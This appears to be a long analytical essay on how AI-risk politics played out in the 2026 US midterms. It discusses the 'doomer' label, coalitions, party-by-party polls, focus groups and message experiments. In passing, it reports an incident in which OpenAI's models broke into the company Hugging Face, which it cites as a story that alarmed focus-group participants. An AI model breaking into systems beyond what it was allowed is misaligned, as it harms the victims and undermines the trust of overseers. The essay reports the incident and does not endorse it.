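Before the campaign began, several journalists had described it as a contest about doomers. A Punchbowl News report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted in December 2025 called the two networks "boomers" and "doomers". It applied "doomers" to a bipartisan group of former lawmakers who wanted stronger regulation and tighter export controls. The label could therefore cover a Republican who wanted to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons.

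After the election, a Politico headline gave "AI doomers" too much credit by describing them as the winners of 2026. Donors who fear catastrophic AI did help to elect Wiener and Rutinel, and opposing donors achieved little with their money. But other people did much of what the headline credits to doomers. Gage writes that the populist groups think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. The people who voted down data centers were protecting their towns and electricity bills. Calling all of them doomers is a mistake, like treating Geoffrey Hinton as a member of the Berkeley rationalist community.

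Most of the other headlines credited different people. *'There Is One Fight'* (Koebler, 2026), in 404 Media, said voters had rejected "tech oligarchy". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasized anger over data centers, and *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counted data centers, AI and technology oligarchs among the biggest losers. These accounts fit the ads and ballot measures better, but they make it easy to forget how many Democrats would have won without mentioning technology.

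The Politico headline could help or hurt the label's reputation. Politicians like to be on the winning side, and doomers who win elections are harder to ridicule. But Republicans had just lost badly, and a story about doomers beating them would confirm what Sacks had been saying about whose side AI-risk advocates are on.

### A broad coalition or a narrow one

AI-risk advocates disagree about how closely to work with the populists. Sun told 80,000 Hours that some advocates, including people at the Future of Life Institute, want the alliance because the populists already have networks, supporters they can mobilize and relationships with lawmakers. A parent who never follows an argument about superintelligence may still call a senator about chatbots and children. The November votes support this view, since no bill about catastrophic risk has ever had the kind of popular backing the data center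 measures had. A broad coalition is also harder to dismiss as a Berkeley subculture.

The main worry about the alliance is that Congress may pass the wrong laws. Politicians have limited time for AI, and Sun thought it would be a serious waste to spend it on how much water data centers use. She also observed that many politicians use AI to justify what they already wanted, such as a tax on large companies. If a town bans a data center, the company may build it in the next county and train the same model there. If the ban satisfies voters, their representatives can claim to have dealt with AI even though the danger that worries Hinton is as large as before.

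The other worry is partisanship. According to Gage, the populist groups want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry, while Public First believes both parties have to take up the issue. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which Democrats still lack despite their gains, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, their senators will have less reason to support it, including those who have expressed alarm, such as Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz. A lasting law will probably need support from both parties, whichever one voters trust more on AI.

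Almost any Republican in a close race was likely to lose in 2026, so Public First's losses do not show that its bipartisan approach was a mistake. In a good Republican year, its Democrats might have lost instead. But a group that backs candidates in both parties will sometimes work against people whose votes it needs later. In Alabama, the network spent $960,000 in the primary to help Marques, who then lost to the Democrat Shomari Figures, so Figures has little reason to be grateful.

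The broad coalition may not hold together anyway. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that very different kinds of Democrats won and expect them to divide over policy. Sun suggested a compromise in which populists supply public pressure and specialists write precise rules. That seems workable for testing and incident reporting, which hardly any voter opposes. It is less likely to work for a data center moratorium, because populists want the moratorium itself and would notice if specialists left it out.

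Anthropic's money is also an obstacle. Guardrails Alliance says it wants "to make AI money politically toxic", and voters who accept that message are unlikely to make an exception for Public First. AI-risk advocates also disagree about Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute over whether to press developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible of them in the lead. Advocates who want Anthropic in the lead have reason to welcome its money and to prefer narrow rules it can accept, while those who want all the companies to stop have more in common with the Ohio voters who would not let them build.

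## What polls and experiments measure

Pollsters can ask people about AI directly, and experiments can isolate the effect of one message or one messenger. A vote for Alex Bores or against a data center does not show whether anyone discounts a warning about AI because of who gave it. Pollsters asked Americans about AI so often in 2026, and about several different opinions, that every side can find a result that supports it. A Republican might think AI could kill people, want strict rules for it and distrust OpenAI, but trust Donald Trump to handle AI better than a Democrat would.

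If the rationalists' reputation has hurt their cause with the public, the damage should be clearest in public belief that AI is dangerous, the claim they are known for. Support for regulation could stay high even if everyone thought Eliezer Yudkowsky was a crank, and trust in AI companies and political parties depends even less on his reputation.

### The 2026 polls by party

AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the panel's views in late September. The margin of error is 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, including people who only lean toward a party (AP-NORC, 2026). Fox News samples at random from a national voter file, and *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports its April results.

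YouGov instead weights a panel of volunteers to resemble the population. The figures in YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) come from its polls for The Economist. The Economist/YouGov (2026) questioned only registered voters in September, but the earlier poll covered all adult citizens. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania questioned mostly the same people in early spring and again in summer. yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site, gives some results by party from the Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October.

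Some of the other pollsters have political commitments. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. *Trump and AI* (2026), the one-page results of a survey taken on September 15 and 16, does not name a sponsor. Its method description closely resembles that in *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, so the same firm may have run both surveys, but this does not establish who paid for the later one.

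| Poll | Dates and sample | Question or answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1, 1,604 adult citizens | AI is advancing too quickly | D 71%, I 59%, R 66% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too quickly | D 76%, R 54% |
| YouGov | September 18–21, 1,401 registered voters | The risks of AI are very serious | D 53%, I 45%, R 29% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19, 1,320 adults | The government has done too little to regulate AI | D 80%, I 61%, R 58% |
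| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16, 1,007 likely voters | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | D 80%, I 77%, R 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in yam News | September 30–October 5, registered voters | Supports stricter regulation of AI | D 80%, R 61% |
| Navigator Research | Published October 21 | Wants more regulation of AI | D 74%, I 56%, R 61% |
| Harris Poll, in Axios | 2026 | OpenAI's reputation score | 12 points higher among R than D (1 point in 2024) |
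| Fox News, in Balara | April 17–20, 1,001 registered voters | Opinion of AI | Unfavorable: D 61%, I 64%. Favorable: R 53% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16, 1,007 likely voters | Approves of Trump's handling of AI | D 4%, I 15%, R 40% |

### Belief in the danger

The share of Americans who seem to expect AI to wipe out humanity depends heavily on the wording of the question. In its late May poll, YouGov asked about the claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. This is Yudkowsky's position, though YouGov did not name him. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that at almost the same time, 27% of registered voters told the magazine The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

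The September figures are much higher. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. Jacob Coxon's warning came between the two sets of polls and probably raised concern, but most of the difference must come from asking what AI "could" do rather than what it "will" or is "likely" to do. An AI-risk advocate can therefore cite a real poll to say that three-quarters of Americans worry about extinction, and an accelerationist can cite another to say that only a fifth believe Yudkowsky.

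People who expect AI to cause extinction do not necessarily vote on that basis. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. More than nine in ten of those who expected AI to end humanity cared more about at least two other issues. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. Many of them may also not quite believe it, since people can tell a pollster that humanity is doomed without having to act on it.

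According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Concern grew most among the people most likely to have read the New York Times, the Guardian and the TESCREAL critique, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these turned the left against warnings about AI risk. Conservatives' concern did not fall. But three years of stronger models and alarming incidents ought to have worried them too, so something may have held their concern back. Possible causes include David Sacks's attacks on "doomers", Trump's enthusiasm for AI, and the ordinary tendency to worry less when one's own party is in power. The poll cannot separate these effects.

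### Support for rules

Most Republicans favor regulation or put safety first in every poll in the table that includes such a question, even though fewer than a third consider the risks of AI very serious. That is unusual for a party that generally dislikes regulation. In November 2025 Demand Progress asked likely voters what worried them more about government regulation of business in general, and the parties' answers were 34 points apart, compared with nine points on a similar question about AI.

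Some of this support is easy to get. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but few people would probably object to one. Questions that mention a tradeoff are more informative. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters which worried them more, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation worried more of them, by 43% to 33%, and Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call it the greater worry (48% to 42%).

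In a summer 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favored five proposals before Congress to regulate AI, and an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Support therefore seems to hold at least when people briefly hear the opposing arguments.

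The parties disagree more about what the government should try to achieve. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC survey, says that Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats care more about the environment. Trump's voters in the Politico poll were also particularly likely to put staying ahead of other countries first. A Republican who thinks AI is dangerous but fears that China will build it anyway may oppose a slowdown without having any opinion of the people who asked for one.

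Data centers divide the parties in a similar way. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building them, yam News reports. But in UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed one by 42% to 25%.

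### Trust in companies and parties

Opinion of AI companies has become more partisan since Trump returned to office. Axios reported in 2026 that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, after being almost the same in both parties two years earlier. The gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said all the companies except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

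Republicans and Democrats gave Anthropic scores one point apart. It ranked 15th among the hundred most visible companies in the country, and OpenAI ranked 68th. Sacks had been calling Anthropic's leaders doomers for months, and the company had already fallen out with the Pentagon. Still, the label had done little visible damage to the company's reputation among Republican voters. If they had taken it seriously, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. Many of them may know Anthropic only as the maker of a useful chatbot and may never have heard the label.

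Despite their better opinion of OpenAI, 58% of Republicans in the Demand Progress survey distrusted AI companies to make safety enough of a priority, as did 78% of Democrats. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. This matters to AI-risk advocates, who often quote warnings from leaders such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

Neither party has an obvious lead on AI. When Fox News asked voters in April to choose between the parties, they preferred the Democrats by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. AP-NORC's September poll let people reject both parties, and 39% did, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. The same week, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that independents were siding with the Democrats on AI, among other issues. In that poll, 71% of respondents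 preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

Trump's supporters have been slow to endorse his handling of AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest were unsure. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans thought his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. If party leaders' cues explain the division over AI, many Republicans had not picked them up by October.

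### Before and after September 14

Trump's "hoax" posts of September 14 gave Republicans the clearest cue they had received about AI. The best way to measure their effect would be to compare each party's answers to the same question shortly before and shortly after the posts. No pollster seems to have published such a comparison, and the closest substitutes all have problems.

In late May, Republicans were five points less likely than Democrats to tell YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC survey, two weeks after Trump's posts, the gap was 22 points. The Republican figure was 12 points lower than YouGov's, and sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about eight. Republicans may have been following Trump's cue. But AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which could remind Republicans of the race with China, and the two organizations recruit respondents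 differently. YouGov's own results also vary. When it asked a similar question earlier in May, 71% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast, six points higher than its result three weeks later.

Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after September 14. In late September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That suggests the posts did not shift overall opinion, but a rise in that share among Democrats could have offset a fall among Republicans.

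Annenberg has the best figures for change by party, though both of its surveys came before the posts. Between early spring and summer, the share saying that government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Changes this small could be due to chance. Opposition to a new data center in one's own area rose far more, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Republican opposition was therefore growing at least as fast as Democratic opposition a few months before Trump told Republicans that opponents of data centers were part of a conspiracy.

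Even a perfectly timed poll could not isolate the effect of Trump's posts, because Coxon had resigned six days earlier. Coxon's warning probably made people more worried, and the posts probably made some of them less worried. The polls do show that the posts did not persuade most Republicans to stop caring about safety, let alone convince them that the danger is imaginary. In the survey that began the day after the posts, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, though the figure might have been higher without them.

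### Warnings from executives and a real incident

Researchers can test messages by changing what people hear and watching how they respond. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of such tests, which the firm ran in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part.

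In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, more details emerged about the July break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of what the models had done. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and both conservatives and liberals found the future dangers more plausible than in July.

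This is some evidence that the messenger matters on the right. But the messengers were technology executives, and conservatives have long distrusted Big Tech, so the result isn't direct evidence about rationalists. It does suggest that citing incidents could get around a bad reputation of any kind, because a listener can accept that OpenAI's models broke into a company without trusting Altman or Yudkowsky.

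Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These included government tests, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that rules would constrain the United States but not China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. Geoffrey Miller had told the National Conservatism conference to demand something similar.

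Focus groups are good for discovering arguments and objections but poor for measuring how common they are. The participants are few, do not represent all conservatives or liberals, and can influence one another. Engagious did not publish the size of its groups or the dial scores. It also made other changes between rounds, any of which could have helped. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanizing, which scored better. A participant who was horrified in August may also have forgotten about it by November or heard a good reply.

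### Experiments on AI-risk stories

Larger experiments have tested the left's charge that talk of extinction is a distraction. In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present effects on society, or its benefits, then asked how worried the participants were about various outcomes.

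Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, whatever they had read. The catastrophic headlines raised their concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms. The study is large, and its central finding is persuasive about ordinary readers' worries. But people answering a survey can say they are very worried about everything. A tougher test would ask participants to divide a fixed budget or a fixed number of congressional hearings among the problems. If those who read the catastrophic headlines gave less to bias and surveillance, the critics would be partly right.

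People who read apocalyptic headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments became more concerned about catastrophe, which is evidence against a second common belief, that readers simply dismiss such headlines. The experiments varied the story but not its source, so they don't show whether the headlines would have the same effect if readers knew the warning came from rationalists in Berkeley.

In "Why They Disagree" (2025), Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak used several language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including "doomers" and their opponents, the "boomers". They sorted each speaker's premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. The two sides mostly shared their moral values, but on extinction they disagreed about causes, especially whether engineers can design a complex system to behave as intended or whether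 its behavior emerges in ways nobody controls.

If that is correct, the experts disagree more about how machines work than about which group is respectable. But guests on a long podcast come prepared to give reasons, and few would admit on air that they reject an argument because they dislike the people who make it. The analysis would therefore miss much of reputation's effect, even if that effect were large. The guests also have far more developed views than most voters.

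Experiments can also include politicians, though they are harder to recruit. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, randomly varying the messages, and tracked who engaged with the material. Stories drew at least as much engagement as expert information. They did not vary the source's political reputation, though their method would allow it.

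### Party cues and the climate precedent

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how a party leader's stated position changes opinion about AI. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this effect on other issues in "Does Party Trump Ideology?" (2019). They chose issues on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, so they could truthfully tell some people that he supported a policy and others that he opposed it. Many Republicans followed him in either direction, particularly those who knew little about politics. Trump has since called the danger of AI a hoax and also said that he does not mind guardrails, so a researcher could now run the same experiment on AI without inventing a quotation.

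The effect might be large, because people's opinions about AI are still fairly unsettled, and people without firm opinions have more reason to adopt a party leader's. When Annenberg questioned the same people about four months apart, the correlation between their two answers about AI's likely effect on the country was 0.64, and for data centers it was 0.55. A correlation of 1 would mean people kept exactly the same relative positions.

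Climate change is the usual cautionary example of how party cues can affect public opinion. In "Party Cues in the News" (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of American news coverage of climate change with trends in public opinion. They found that Democratic politicians were also prominent in the coverage, alongside the Republican politicians and industry-funded skeptics whom many people blame for Republican voters' skepticism. They concluded that this skepticism had grown partly as a backlash against the Democrats. Conservative media were growing during the same period, so it is difficult to be sure of the cause from these trends, but the explanation fits how people generally respond to the other party's leaders.

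On this account, a warning can become partisan even if the scientists behind it are respectable. Warnings about AI would be more likely to become partisan because of Bernie Sanders and the Democrats' 2026 campaigns than because of Scott Alexander. The large rise in concern among liberals may be an early sign of this shift, because the danger will sound more like a liberal issue as liberals talk about it more.

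AI also differs from climate change in ways that could prevent the same split. Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon were warning about superintelligence before most Democrats were, so Republican voters have heard the warnings from their own side. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on global warming, while the heads of AI companies say openly that their products could be catastrophic. The August focus groups suggest that an AI system breaking into a company makes a more concrete story than a gradual rise in temperature. There is no sign yet of a backlash like the one Merkley and Stecula describe, in which conservatives become less worried as Democrats become more vocal.

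Other countries show that AI risk does not have to divide parties as it does in the United States. In Britain, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up a government institute to test advanced models. The Labour government that followed kept the institute under a slightly different name. In 2024 the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with support from the center right as well as socialists, liberals and Greens, though most of the Act concerns matters other than extinction. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings that alarmed Americans. Both main British parties carried on despite Politico's article about "Silicon Valley doomers", which suggests that what a country's own leaders say matters more than the reputation of rationalists in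 Berkeley.

### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have attached a rationalist, effective altruist or "doomer" label to a warning about AI and measured whether people believed the warning less. The central claim in the argument about reputation, that disliking the messengers leads people to disbelieve the message, is therefore untested.

YouGov ran one half of such an experiment in its late May poll, which asked about Yudkowsky's claim and statements by Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Pope Leo XIV without naming the speakers. People who disliked the pope were about as likely to agree with his ideas as people who liked him. If YouGov had shown the names to a random half of its sample, the difference between the halves would have measured how much each name raised or lowered agreement. Most respondents wouldn't recognize Yudkowsky's name, so a proper test needs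 to explain who he is.

A simple experiment would give everyone the same short warning that companies may lose control of advanced AI. One group would see no source. A second would read that the warning came from computer scientists, and a third that it came from "effective altruists". A fourth would read the same attribution as the third, plus a brief, accurate profile of effective altruists and rationalists that mentioned the group houses and Sam Bankman-Fried. Researchers would then ask everyone whether they thought the danger was real and whether they supported a specific law, such as Hawley's bill to test the most advanced systems. They would also ask about the speaker's character, to learn whether people can dislike a messenger and still accept the warning.

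This would require about 1,570 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop from 50%. With four groups and separate results for Democrats and Republicans, the total comes to roughly 12,500, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi used. A survey of 1,000 people would probably miss an effect of that size, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that there is none.

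A further comparison could separate the effect of the "doomer" label from the effect of Trump's opinion. Some Republicans would read that Trump considers the warnings exaggerated, and others would read that he also blames them on "doomers" funded by effective altruist billionaires. If both versions lowered concern equally, the label would have no additional effect.

The results would still need adjusting for how few people know about the communities. By the lenient estimate from 2022, about 7% of American adults knew what effective altruism was. If only they had seen anything like the unflattering profile, and it lowered their belief in the danger by ten points, belief among the whole public would fall by about 0.7 points, too little for any of the polls in the table to detect. The share who know of it may be higher now, but it would have to be many times higher for the communities' reputation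 to explain a 20-point gap between the parties.

Many congressional staff and state legislators, by contrast, do know the labels. An AI safety group that has effective altruist donors could offer legislators a briefing, mention the donors in a random half of the invitations, and count the replies. This would deceive no one, and it would test what seems the most plausible version of the theory, that the reputation influences a few thousand people in politics. If mentioning the donors made only Republican offices decline more often, the label would be helping to divide the parties. If it made offices of both parties decline more often, the reputation would be hurting AI-risk advocates without explaining why the parties disagree.
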